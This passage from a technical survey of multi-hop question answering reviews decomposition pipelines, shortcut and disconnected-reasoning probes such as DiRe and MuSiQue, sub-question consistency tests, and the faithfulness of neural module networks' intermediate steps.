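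DROP gives a better comparison because ModularQA and the black-box NumNet+V2 both trained and ran on the same subset, about 30% of the development questions. ModularQA scored 87.9 F1 and NumNet+V2 scored 91.6. On 239 questions from the DROP contrast set, which experts made by slightly changing test examples, ModularQA scored higher, with 63.3 against 56.2. Both scores fell a lot, but NumNet+V2's fell more, as one would expect if it relied on patterns that the changes broke. This is evidence that the steps made ModularQA's answers more robust, but it doesn't directly test whether the steps explain the answers.

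### What people preferred

Khot and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare explanations from ModularQA and DecompRC on 155 questions for which both systems had produced a chain. Five workers compared the explanations for each question. The majority trusted ModularQA's answer more in 67% of cases, understood its explanation better in 78% and preferred it overall in 68%.

Better wording could account for much of this. DecompRC's sub-questions are often badly worded. In one example from a later paper, DecompRC turned "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" into "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?" followed by a question about the city of a squadron with a similar name. The bridge entity is an air station that the original question doesn't mention, so cutting up the question could not produce a sub-question asking for the unit's base. A worker who trusts a fluent chain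 more than this one is choosing sensibly, but is judging the chains by how plausible they seem.

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such ratings can't show faithfulness. The votes also didn't measure whether trust was well placed. Workers trusted ModularQA's answers more in two cases out of three, even though the two systems were almost equally accurate on the larger set of 253 questions. ModularQA's interface is a stronger argument for its faithfulness, since the reader had only one sub-question and one paragraph to work from.

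Khot and colleagues checked the reasoning in only 40 of ModularQA's explanations. They judged it valid in 93% of the 28 that had led to correct answers, so ModularQA was probably not often right by accident.

### The case for a final reader that receives everything

A narrow final reader can't recover from an early mistake. If the first step names the wrong school, the follow-up will be about that school, and even a perfect reader will return the wrong city. *Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving the final reader the original question, the earlier sub-question with its answer, and all the selected paragraphs.

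Wang and colleagues' system, StepReasoner, first marks the sentences that matter for the current hop. A question generator trained on SQuAD then writes a sub-question about those sentences, and a separate SQuAD reader answers it. The network that marked the sentences gives the final answer. Unlike a frozen single-hop reader, this network is shared across hops and trained on HotpotQA for all of them at once, with the losses added together, so that a later hop can learn to correct an earlier one.

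Joint training raised StepReasoner's F1 on HotpotQA's development set only slightly, from 82.44 with separately trained stages to 83.03. The same type of network scored 82.76 when it read the question and paragraphs in one pass without sub-questions, so the intermediate questions and answers added 0.27 points. When Wang and colleagues built both systems on the older BERT network, the difference was 0.05 points. The gain was larger, from 46.75 to 48.55, on a stricter score that requires both the exact answer and the exact set of supporting sentences.

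When Wang and colleagues replaced the sub-questions with ones in DecompRC's style, the final reader's F1 fell to 81.66, which is lower than with no sub-questions. The reader was therefore using the sub-questions, and poor ones could mislead it. But it could evidently do nearly all of the task without any.

One displayed step had no role in the answer. In an example about Mary, Queen of Scots, the log contains two sub-questions, which ask where she escaped from and who helped her. The first produced "Loch Leven Castle", which the shared reader then used. Wang and colleagues generated the second only "for better illustration", and the final reader answered the original question instead. In another example, the original question asks where a religious teacher holds his courses, and the second sub-question is "What section does Bhaktivedanta Manor belong to?" This sub-question explains the answer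 poorly, but it can't have affected it.

ONUS, a system from Perez, Lewis and colleagues' *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020), is even more tolerant of bad sub-questions. Fu, Wang and colleagues report in *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) that a program matched each HotpotQA question with similar simple questions, and that ONUS's question writer learned from these rough pairs rather than from human-made decompositions. ONUS can produce strange sub-questions and still answer correctly, as it did when it split "Who passed away first Robert Graves or Dino Buzzati?" into "When was dino buzzati born?" and "Who passed away first?"

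A birth date doesn't show who died first, and the second sub-question doesn't name anyone, so the answer must have come from the original question and its paragraphs, or from luck. This is a practical reason to let the final model keep the original question. ONUS reached a test F1 of 79.34 on HotpotQA, about ten points above DecompRC, without labels for its sub-questions or a dependence on good ones. Because ONUS can answer correctly even when its sub-questions are poor, they explain little about how it reached an answer. Khot and colleagues observe that ONUS uses them mainly to retrieve evidence.

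Some questions need a step after the last sub-question. To decide who died first, a system has to find two dates, compare them, and use the original question to tell whether the answer is the earlier or the later one. The module that compares them doesn't need the paragraphs. Fu and colleagues use a small network, the Comparator, that receives only the original question and the two values. They tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions that combines Wikipedia text with a database of facts and includes many comparisons. Adding the Comparator to DecompRC raised F1 from 41.57 to 61.46. Fu and colleagues' own system, whose three modules were trained independently, reached 74.51.

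ModularQA's calculator fills the same role with program code, which is easier to inspect than a neural network. So the need for a final comparison justifies giving the last module the original question and the intermediate values, but not all the evidence again.

### Language-model pipelines of 2025 and 2026

The scores above are now mainly of historical interest because recent systems use general-purpose language models in place of small trained readers. Their designers usually leave the language model frozen, but freezing it does not keep the reasoning visible, since the model can already combine facts.

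*ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate prompts to decompose the question, fill in earlier answers, rank passages, answer, and verify. A last prompt receives the original question and all the sub-questions, answers and written reasoning. If the final answer fails verification, the system diagnoses the probable error and tries a new decomposition. When the system used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a judging model accepted 73.2% of its answers on a sample of HotpotQA and 38.8% on MuSiQue, a harder dataset whose questions take two to four hops.

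*CompactRAG* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the older pipelines in how it handles the hops and further from them in its final step. A language model first rewrites the whole collection of texts as short question-answer pairs. When a user asks a question, the language model splits it into sub-questions, and two small trained networks handle the hops. One extracts each answer from the retrieved pairs, and the other inserts that answer into the next sub-question. A final call then gives the language model the original question, the sub-questions, their answers and all the retrieved pairs.

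*HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) stores facts as a network of statements linked by the people, places and things they mention. Each answered sub-question determines where in this network the next search begins. If the system answers every sub-question, it combines those answers in a last step to answer the original question. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, it reached F1 scores of 59.23 on MuSiQue, 76.64 on HotpotQA and 80.01 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

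*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) requires the language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy one sentence from a retrieved passage as evidence for each hop and give a short answer based on it. The same model then acts as the final reader, answering the original question from five passages and a list of the sub-questions and their answers. The full method runs this process several times and merges the results. It scored 63.0 F1 on MuSiQue, higher than HyperProve, which uses a model more than twice as large.

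In the table, "route around the steps" means a way for the system to produce an answer that doesn't depend on the displayed sub-questions.

| System | What the final module receives | Trained on multi-hop questions by its designers? | Route around the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malon and Bai | A follow-up and one premise | No, SQuAD 2.0 only | The original question can go straight to the reader |
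| DecompRC | The last sub-question, with each paragraph separately | No, single-hop questions only | It can leave the question unsplit |
| ModularQA | The last sub-question and one paragraph, or values for the calculator | No, but the chain scorer is | None |
| StepReasoner | The original question, the earlier sub-question and answer, and the selected paragraphs | Yes, jointly for all hops | The final reader has everything it needs to answer directly |
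| ComposeRAG | The original question and the history of steps | No | A separate one-step path |
| CompactRAG | The original question, sub-answers and retrieved pairs | No | The final model can answer from the pairs |
| HyperProve | The original question and sub-answers | No | A fallback reader with passages |
| SupportChain | The original question, notes and five passages | No | The passages, and a separate direct reading |

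All four recent systems give the original question to the final model. ComposeRAG withholds the passages at that step, as does HyperProve when all its sub-questions have answers, so the final model has to rely on the written answers or on what it learned in training. In CompactRAG and SupportChain, the final model can also answer the original question directly from the evidence.

### Hiding the steps from the final model

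Gu's experiments come closest to measuring what the final model does with the steps. Gu changed one part of a single run at a time and recorded the change in F1:

| Change to the final stage | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reader receives passages but no notes | −4.64 | −0.65 | +1.92 |
| Final reader receives notes but no passages | −4.89 | −2.48 | −8.37 |
| No final reader; the last hop's answer stands | −1.49 | −45.75 | −21.93 |

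On HotpotQA, the final reader did slightly better without the notes, so it could combine the facts it needed from the passages alone. The notes still matter indirectly, because the hops determine which passages the reader receives. But a person who takes the notes as the reasoning behind a HotpotQA answer would often be mistaken. On MuSiQue, hiding the notes lowered the score by 4.64 points, so the reader did depend on them there.

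Removing the final reader gives a pipeline much like Malon and Bai's, in which the answer to the last sub-question is the answer to the whole. The loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA looks disastrous, but Gu attributes it to comparison questions, which need a final step that this version doesn't have. HotpotQA has comparison questions too. On MuSiQue, the loss was only 1.49 points. That is a useful estimate of what visible joining costs when the questions form real chains, and it is small. (The reader at each hop was still a general-purpose model with eight passages, so some joining could occur within a hop.)

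Experiments with ComposeRAG point to the same difference between datasets. Adding decomposition to a plain pipeline raised the share of accepted answers from 62.5% to 65.0% on 200 HotpotQA questions, and from 19.5% to 36.0% on 200 MuSiQue questions. A high HotpotQA score is therefore poor evidence that a system's sub-questions help it answer, which fits with how often Malon and Bai's reader could answer without the first premise.

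In an ablation of CompactRAG, Yang and colleagues removed both the network that extracts intermediate answers and the one that inserts them into the next sub-question. The system then searched with the raw sub-questions, including ones like "Where was he born?" Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 58.4% on 250 HotpotQA questions and from 41.2% to 32.6% on MuSiQue. The final model still got more than half of the HotpotQA questions right without intermediate answers, so it must have done any combining of facts itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the final model used the intermediate answers directly or only benefited from the better search results they produced.

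### Steps that quote real sentences and still go wrong

A quotation makes a step easier to check, since a program can confirm that the sentence appears in the cited passage. In SupportChain, 95% to 99% of hops included a sentence quoted word for word from that passage. This rules out invented evidence for those hops, but the quoted sentence may still not support the answer.

One MuSiQue question asks who met on November 22 with the leader who was visiting the place Steven Spielberg's grandparents came from. In one run, the first step correctly identified the place as Ukraine. The second step, which looked for the leader visiting Ukraine, returned Pope John Paul II and quoted a real sentence about an upcoming meeting between the pope and Mikhail Gorbachev. The final answer was therefore Gorbachev, but he was the visiting leader, and the correct answer was the pope. Two other runs quoted a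 sentence about Gorbachev's visit to Ukraine and answered correctly.

Gu looked for the first hop that failed in development questions from MuSiQue. In 33.2% of the questions, the system retrieved the right passage at that hop but drew the wrong answer from it. It failed to find the passage in only 5.2%. Most of the failures were therefore reading errors, which a person has a fair chance of catching by comparing the quoted sentence with the answer.

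A step can also be right without any support in the retrieved text. Wu and colleagues examined 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that Search-o1, a language model that searches as it reasons, answered correctly and ComposeRAG did not. About 18% of Search-o1's answers to these questions had no direct support in the text it had retrieved. In one case, the question was when the editor of a magazine called The Texas Ranger was born. The retrieved text didn't identify the editor, and the model supplied a name from memory before giving the birth date. A single-hop SQuAD reader could not have done this because it can only return a phrase from the paragraph, which is one advantage the older design has over frozen language models.

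ComposeRAG's verification step is meant to reject unsupported answers, which may have led it to reject some that were correct. With one open-weight model, ComposeRAG scored 72.0% on this dataset, compared with 80.8% for Search-o1, which used a different model. Scoring only accuracy thus rewards a system for filling gaps from memory, even when its log contains no evidence for the missing step.

### Answers that bypass the steps

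ComposeRAG can first try to answer the original question with a single search. If the verifier accepts the answer, the system returns it without writing any sub-questions. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this shortcut reduced the average number of tokens (the word pieces a model processes) from 1,219 to 832 and raised the share of accepted answers from 68.0% to 69.5%. The shortcut isn't misleading as long as the log records which path produced the answer.

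If even one sub-question remains unanswered at the end, HyperProve gives a fallback reader the original question, the ten best passages and the facts collected so far. This reader can combine the facts in any way, much as in the pasted-question case that Malon and Bai wanted to prevent. The log may still show the sub-questions that were answered, so a user would have to know that the fallback produced the final answer to judge it. An accuracy score that covers answers from both the sub-questions and the fallback doesn't show whether the reasoning behind either is sound.

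SupportChain mixes a direct answer with the stepwise ones. Its full method merges four attempts, of which three use sub-questions and the fourth reads the top five passages with the original question. A small statistical model estimates from each stepwise attempt's record how likely it is to be right, and the direct reading gets a fixed estimate. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the estimates for the attempts that agree on an answer, the support for that answer is:

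S = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

The answer with the most support wins. Two agreeing attempts with estimates of 0.3 each give a support of 0.51, so a single attempt with an estimate of 0.8 would beat them. The direct reading can also affect which answer wins, though it contributes no visible steps.

SupportChain did about as well without the direct reading. When Gu merged only three stepwise attempts, the average F1 over MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA was 73.4, compared with 73.2 for the full method.

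## Tests of whether readers connect the facts at all

A system can answer a multi-hop question correctly without joining any facts, either in its log or inside a network. Malon and Bai's reader often did so when given only the original question and the second premise. Researchers measure how common this is by removing part of the evidence to see whether the system still answers correctly, and by asking the intermediate questions separately.

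### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues tested HotpotQA with a reader that could not combine information across paragraphs. In the distractor setting, it processed each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing an answer and a score for the possibility that the paragraph contained no answer. The system returned the answer from the paragraph where that score was lowest. It reached an F1 of 67.08, while the best competing system in their comparison, as of March 2019, scored 69.76.

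People can also often answer bridge questions without seeing both gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the paragraph that contains the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other gold paragraph. The students' F1 was 82.06. A second group, who had all ten paragraphs, scored 87.37, so the missing paragraph added only about five points.

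A reader can answer some multi-hop questions without connecting the facts. An example is the question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. In the distractor setting, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, the bonobo, and it gives a former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". A reader can return that name without learning which animal the reserve protects. In this shortcut, called entity-type matching, the reader uses the question to determine what type of thing the answer is, then returns the only candidate of that type in the text.

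To test how well a reader can do by type matching, Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting at the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which leaves out both the animal and the reserve. The reader's F1 fell by only about 15 points, to 52.13.

They also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, based on the ten paragraphs given with each. Only 27 needed several hops. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and it needs more than one hop because the distractors mention other universities. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so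 the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight needed only a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

The answers to comparison questions were harder to guess. On those that clearly need two facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the reader's F1 was 54.46, close to chance. The shortcuts are therefore mostly in bridge questions, which follow-up questions are meant to handle.

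### Choosing harder distractors

If weak distractors cause the problem, stronger ones might fix it. For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia that best matched the question's words, and kept as distractors the eight that their reader rated most likely to contain the answer. With these distractors, the reader's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84.

Min and colleagues then chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the reader. Its F1 on the harder distractors rose to 60.10. The retrained reader still processed one paragraph at a time, so it can't have learned to combine facts from different paragraphs and must have found other cues that distinguish the right paragraph from the new distractors. When they also required the distractors to be about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, the original reader's F1 fell to 40.73,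 and retraining raised it to 58.42.

A reader may score low on adversarial distractors only because it hasn't been trained on that kind of distractor, so a low score doesn't show that the dataset requires joining facts.

### Measuring disconnected reasoning

The one-paragraph reader shows that a system can score well without connecting facts, but other systems might reach similar scores by connecting them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a probe that estimates how much of any reader's score could come from "disconnected reasoning", in which the reader handles the supporting facts independently.

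Let Q be the question, C the context, A the reference answer and F the set of supporting facts. Split F into two parts, F₁ and F₂, that don't overlap and are not empty. Then run the reader twice, leaving out one part each time:

a₁, s₁ = Reader(Q, C without F₂)

a₂, s₂ = Reader(Q, C without F₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are answers, and s₁ and s₂ are the reader's confidence in them. The reader's behavior on Q counts as disconnected if the answer with the higher confidence is A. Neither run had all the facts, and choosing between their answers doesn't combine the facts.

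One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. Suppose the reader returns "India" with a confidence of 0.8 without the Cold War fact, because no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent. Without the India fact, it returns another country with a confidence of 0.2. The probe keeps "India", which is correct, so the question counts as disconnected.

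Suppose the context also mentions Ghana's independence in 1957. Without the Cold War fact, nothing in the context favors India over Ghana. If the reader answers Ghana, the probe gets the question wrong. A correct answer with the full context would then suggest that the reader had used the 1947 date.

Two supporting facts can be split into two groups in only one way, while k facts can be split in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Success on any of these splits counts as disconnected reasoning, since a reader might join two facts out of three and guess the rest.

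The probe credits each question with the lower of two scores, the reader's F1 on the original question and its F1 on the probe. That way, a lucky answer on the probe doesn't count if the reader got the original question wrong. The average is the part of the total that disconnected reasoning could explain:

score from connecting facts = total score − average of min(original score, probe score)

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 after training on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could explain 54.4 of those points, which leaves 17.5 for connecting facts. A much simpler network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from connecting facts. Most of XLNet's apparent progress was therefore in answering without connecting the facts.

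As a check, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time. It scored 67.4 on the original questions and almost the same on the probe, as expected of a model that can't connect paragraphs.

The figure of 17.5 is still an estimate. A reader might connect the facts when it has both and guess when one is missing, and the probe would count its answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues also note that the probe is unfair to a reader that has already stored the missing fact and connects it properly. But a reader may also fail the probe only because the context was altered, and even a reader that needed both facts may not have combined them sensibly.

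The probe is also relevant to systems that display supporting facts as their explanation. After training on the probe's incomplete contexts, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, although its input never contained both at once. So a system can highlight the right pair of paragraphs without having used either to find the other.

### Making the reader notice missing evidence

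A reader that handles facts separately has no reason to react when one of them disappears. Trivedi and colleagues used this to make HotpotQA harder, with what they call a contrastive support sufficiency transformation. It turns each question into three cases:

1. The context lacks the first supporting fact. The correct label is "insufficient".
2. The context lacks the second supporting fact. The correct label is again "insufficient".
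3. The context has both facts but lacks one randomly chosen distractor, so that all three contexts have the same number of paragraphs. The correct label is "sufficient", and the reader must also answer the question.

A reader that gets any of the three labels wrong scores zero. Otherwise, it gets its usual score for the answer in the third case.

In the India example, removing the Cold War fact might leave a paragraph about another war, which began in 1950. A reader that looks separately for "a war starting" and "a country becoming independent" finds both and labels the context sufficient. To correctly label it insufficient, the reader has to compare 1950 with 1947, the year India became independent, and find that they don't match.

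The transformation made shortcuts less effective. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet specifically to score well through disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 F1 on the original answers but 40.7 on the transformed version. The one-paragraph XLNet fell from 67.4 to 44.1. Both transformed scores are still well above zero, partly because a reader can learn to check for each fact separately.

Scores barely changed when all three contexts contained both facts and the reader had to get all three right, so the stricter scoring didn't cause the drop by itself. The distractors could also rarely replace the missing fact, since annotators who checked 115 questions found only two where this was possible.

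Malon and Bai also trained their controller and reader to detect missing evidence, but both process one paragraph at a time, so the training doesn't teach them to detect when two paragraphs fail to connect.

### Asking the intermediate questions

A reader that works through a question in steps should be able to answer the sub-question at each step. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested this on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*. For each question, they used DecompRC's splitter to draft two sub-questions and a set of rules to find the bridge entity. Annotators then corrected the drafts and removed questions that didn't need several hops.

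One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The movie is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. The tested system answered 1999, but when asked to name the movie, it answered *True Lies*. The system could have found the year near the words "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the movie.

Tang and colleagues tested DecompRC and two systems that build a graph of the names in the text, DFGN and CogQA. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 questions on which each system matched the original answer exactly, divided according to which sub-questions it also got right:

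| Sub-questions answered correctly | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Only the first | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Only the second | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Neither | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| All correct answers to the original question | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |

For DecompRC, the cases with at least one failed sub-question add up to 7.2 + 19.1 + 5.5 = 31.8. Dividing by 63.1 gives a failure rate of 50.4%. The same calculation gives 60.4% for DFGN and 49.8% for CogQA. In all three systems, the most common failure was to get the first sub-question wrong and the second right, as one would expect from a reader that goes straight to the text around the answer.

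DecompRC's result is the most surprising, because it answers questions by splitting them into simpler ones. Finding two sensible sub-questions in its log doesn't guarantee that it can answer both.

Exact matching inflates these failure rates because it counts, for example, "City of Angles" as wrong when the reference is "City of Angles (film)". Under a looser standard that accepts most such answers, the figures in Tang and colleagues' paper give failure rates of 48.9% for DFGN, 38.4% for DecompRC and 38.9% for CogQA.

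A more basic limit of the test is that answers to the sub-questions don't prove how the reader answered the original question. A reader trained on long questions may fail a short one about a fact it used successfully in the long one, so a failure is only a reason to doubt that it followed the steps. A reader that answers both sub-questions correctly may still have ignored the first fact when it answered the original, so correct answers show only that it could have followed the steps.

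### Language models and plausible false chains

General-purpose language models might guess less because they have no special training on HotpotQA's patterns. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) repeated the sub-question test with Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. When the model answered the original question correctly, it still failed a sub-question in about 20% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which accepted any answer with an F1 above 0.5. In 25% of all cases, the model got the original question wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly.

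The problem persisted in a stronger model. *MoreHopQA* (2024) reports that for 28.7% of the questions tested, GPT-4 answered the original two-hop question correctly but failed one of its sub-questions. The percentage would be higher if the denominator excluded the two-hop questions GPT-4 got wrong.

Bhuiya and colleagues also wrote distractors that form a complete but false chain. One question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. An added paragraph says the team played its playoff games at the "Maple Leaf Arena", and another says this arena holds 4,500. A careful reader can rule out this chain because the question is about home games.

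With such chains in the context, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-13B's from 45.8 to 33.8. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version, which had four false paragraphs. By contrast, an older set of distractors that only repeated words from the question did not hurt the three open-weight models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested with it.

These errors are partly evidence that the models do join facts. Two false paragraphs that formed a chain hurt the open-weight models' performance more than two unrelated ones, which suggests that these models can fail by following the wrong chain. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, by a small margin. Earlier readers often followed no chain. The performance of an older type of network trained on HotpotQA fell most when all the false paragraphs resembled the one with the answer, as word matching would predict.

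### Building questions that block shortcuts

HotpotQA asked people to write multi-hop questions in the hope that the questions would need both facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and joined them only when a strong reader could not skip a step.

One of their questions is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" It combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Let q₁ and q₂ be the single-hop questions and a₁ and a₂ their answers. The pair has to meet two conditions:

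Reader(q₂ with a₁ removed, C) ≠ a₂

Reader(q₁, no text) ≠ a₁

The first condition requires the reader to fail on "Who succeeded ___?" If it answers correctly, the rest of the question or the choice of paragraphs reveals the answer. The second requires that the reader can't answer the opening question from memory. In practice, the filter used word overlap instead of exact matches, and only 26.5% of the candidates for q₂ passed.

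Trivedi and colleagues explain why such filtering matters more as chains get longer. Suppose a reader gets each hop right with probability p. If the hops are independent, it gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last hop with probability r without knowing the earlier answers. It can then skip the earlier hops, and r doesn't shrink as k grows. With p = 0.8 and four hops, answering every hop succeeds about 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time is better.

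The construction also blocks other shortcuts. The training questions share no single-hop questions, answers or supporting paragraphs with the test questions, so a reader can't succeed by relying on memorized ones. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors come from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions, so a reader can't recognize the useful paragraphs by their style. Crowd workers then wrote the combined questions in natural English. The dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, each with its sub-questions and intermediate answers.

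A one-paragraph reader scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The score that a reader could reach by disconnected reasoning was 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue, so MuSiQue has fewer shortcuts but still has some. A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one hop, and the reader has to get both right. The one-paragraph reader scored 2.3 on this version.

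Trivedi and colleagues also tested a pipeline much like the ones that answer through follow-up questions. One network splits the question, and a reader trained only on single-hop questions answers the pieces in order. On the validation questions, the pipeline scored 49.8 F1, compared with 47.3 for the same kind of reader trained to answer the whole question at once. On the test questions, the pipeline scored 49.0 and the other reader 52.3. So on a dataset with few shortcuts, restricting the reader to single-hop questions lowered F1 only slightly or not at all, although the restricted reader received all 20 paragraphs at every hop.

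The pipeline's scores fell as the chains got longer, from 57.9 on two hops to 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four, a pattern that resembles pᵏ. A simpler network that read everything in one pass stayed near 42 regardless of the number of hops, which resembles r. The flat score is a reason to suspect that this network doesn't complete every hop, though it isn't proof, since the questions also differ in other ways.

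### Stepwise tests in 2026

Recent tests, like MuSiQue, supply the answer to every step. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends MuSiQue's two-hop questions to four hops, one of which always involves a calculation. Reviewers checked the 967 test questions by hand. One question asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

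The models received four answer options but no passages, so the test measures what they know and can combine without searching. When answering directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, got each of the first three steps right 85% to 87% of the time and the last step 66% of the time. Its score on the whole question was 49%, which rose to 71% when it could write out its reasoning first.

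When models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, their accuracy averaged only about 60% on questions whose four steps they had all answered correctly. Writing out the reasoning added 21.9 points on these questions, but nothing on questions where a model had missed three of the steps. The models thus often failed to combine facts they could recall unless they wrote out the reasoning, and writing it out didn't supply facts they couldn't recall.

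Gu and colleagues also used Omanic to measure how mistakes spread. They posed the later steps once with the correct earlier answers filled in and once with the model's own. With direct answers, the error rate on the last step was 28.3% given the correct earlier answers and 33.0% given the model's own, so most errors at that step did not come from earlier mistakes.

A similar test for systems that search checks whether the retrieved text supports each step. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined a pipeline in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote sub-questions and searched for each. A judging model found the needed fact in the retrieved text for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops.

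They then trained a small network to flag hops whose text lacked the fact. The pipeline answered 68.7% of questions correctly when no hop was flagged, 52.9% with one flagged hop and 44.9% with two. By these figures, about 70% of its correct answers had at least one flagged hop. The network mislabels about one hop in five, so some of these flags are false alarms. But many of the answers with correctly flagged hops must have come from the model's memory or a guess, even though the log shows a search for every step.

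There is also evidence that newer models use all the facts they are given. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) varied the positions of the supporting documents within a long context, using MuSiQue and a second dataset. Accuracy fell to the level of the fact in the worst position. The position of the first fact would not affect a reader that guessed from the last fact alone. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did about as well with the distractors as without them.

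### What freezing does about guessing

Freezing a single-hop reader stops it from learning new cues, but prevents none of the other behaviors in these tests. Min and colleagues' reader regained most of its score on adversarial distractors by learning such cues. A frozen reader still keeps the cues it already has, and Malon and Bai's frozen reader could answer many bridge questions without the first fact.

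The narrow interface can make guessing easier. A one-paragraph reader on HotpotQA has to choose among ten paragraphs, but in the follow-up pipeline the controller has already made that choice, so the reader only has to pick a phrase.

MuSiQue's first condition could serve as a test here. This would mean replacing "bishop gorman" in the follow-up with a blank and giving the reader the same paragraph. If the reader still returns Summerlin, the name in the log had no effect on that answer. The test would be stricter if the reader also received paragraphs about other Nevada high schools, because it would then need the name to choose among them. The extra paragraphs would not let it do the first hop itself as long as none mentioned Cunningham.

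Passing such a test would rule out the simplest guesses, but it would not show that the reader joined the facts in visible steps. A capable reader given the pasted question could fail whenever either fact was removed, answer both sub-questions correctly, and still join the facts internally.

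## Experiments that vary how much a downstream module can do

Malon and Bai did not compare their frozen reader with an unfrozen one, so the nearest evidence comes from other systems that divide a task among modules. In experiments on these systems, researchers kept the task fixed and changed the input, flexibility or training of a downstream module, meaning one that works on another module's output. Some also measured whether the earlier modules still did their own steps.

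### Neural module networks

A neural module network has a parser, which turns a question or statement into a small program, and an executor, which runs it. Each operation in the program is a module with one job, often a small neural network. For the statement "All the dogs are black", about a pair of photographs, the program is:

Equal(Count(Find[dogs]), Count(Filter[black](Find[dogs])))

Find should mark every dog, and Filter should keep only the black ones. If the two counts are equal, the statement is true. The program looks like an explanation because a person can follow it step by step, but training usually adjusts all the modules together to get the final answer right, and that goal doesn't require Find to mark all the dogs.

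*Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) applied this design to HotpotQA. One of its questions is about the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell", and asks which government position she held. The Find module should locate Shirley Temple, and the Relocate module should use that result to locate the position. A third module compares two things, and a fourth does nothing. At each step, a controller network weights the modules and indicates which part of the question matters.

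The modules exchange numbers rather than written text. The "sub-question" is a weighted average of the vectors that represent the question's words, and each step's result is a blend of all the modules' outputs. Every module also receives the whole question and all the passages, so Relocate has enough information to answer without Find, much like a reader that receives a pasted question.

Jiang and Bansal used an extra training signal to push the first Find module toward the bridge entity. Without it, test F1 fell from 62.71 to 57.22, close to the 55.81 of a network with no modules, so the modular structure contributed little by itself. They also found that when the controller and modules trained together, the controller's choices became fixed within 20 iterations. They suspected that joint training also encouraged single-hop shortcuts, so they alternated between updating only the modules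 and updating only the controller.

Experts would choose the same program, Find and then Relocate, for every bridge question. The controller chose it for up to 99.9% of them, which shows only that the controller recognizes the type of question. Jiang and Bansal offered only examples as evidence that Find located the right entity.

### Measuring whether each module does its own step

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured the intermediate outputs. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person reading the program would expect. They supplied correct programs during the test so that parsing mistakes would not count against the modules.

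Their image task was NLVR2, in which a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector proposes boxes, and modules such as Find give each box a probability. Annotators drew the correct boxes for every module on 536 examples. A module gets credit when it gives a probability above 0.5 to a box that overlaps a correct one closely enough. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated in the usual way, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest possible F1 is 0.89, because the detector doesn't always propose a suitable box.

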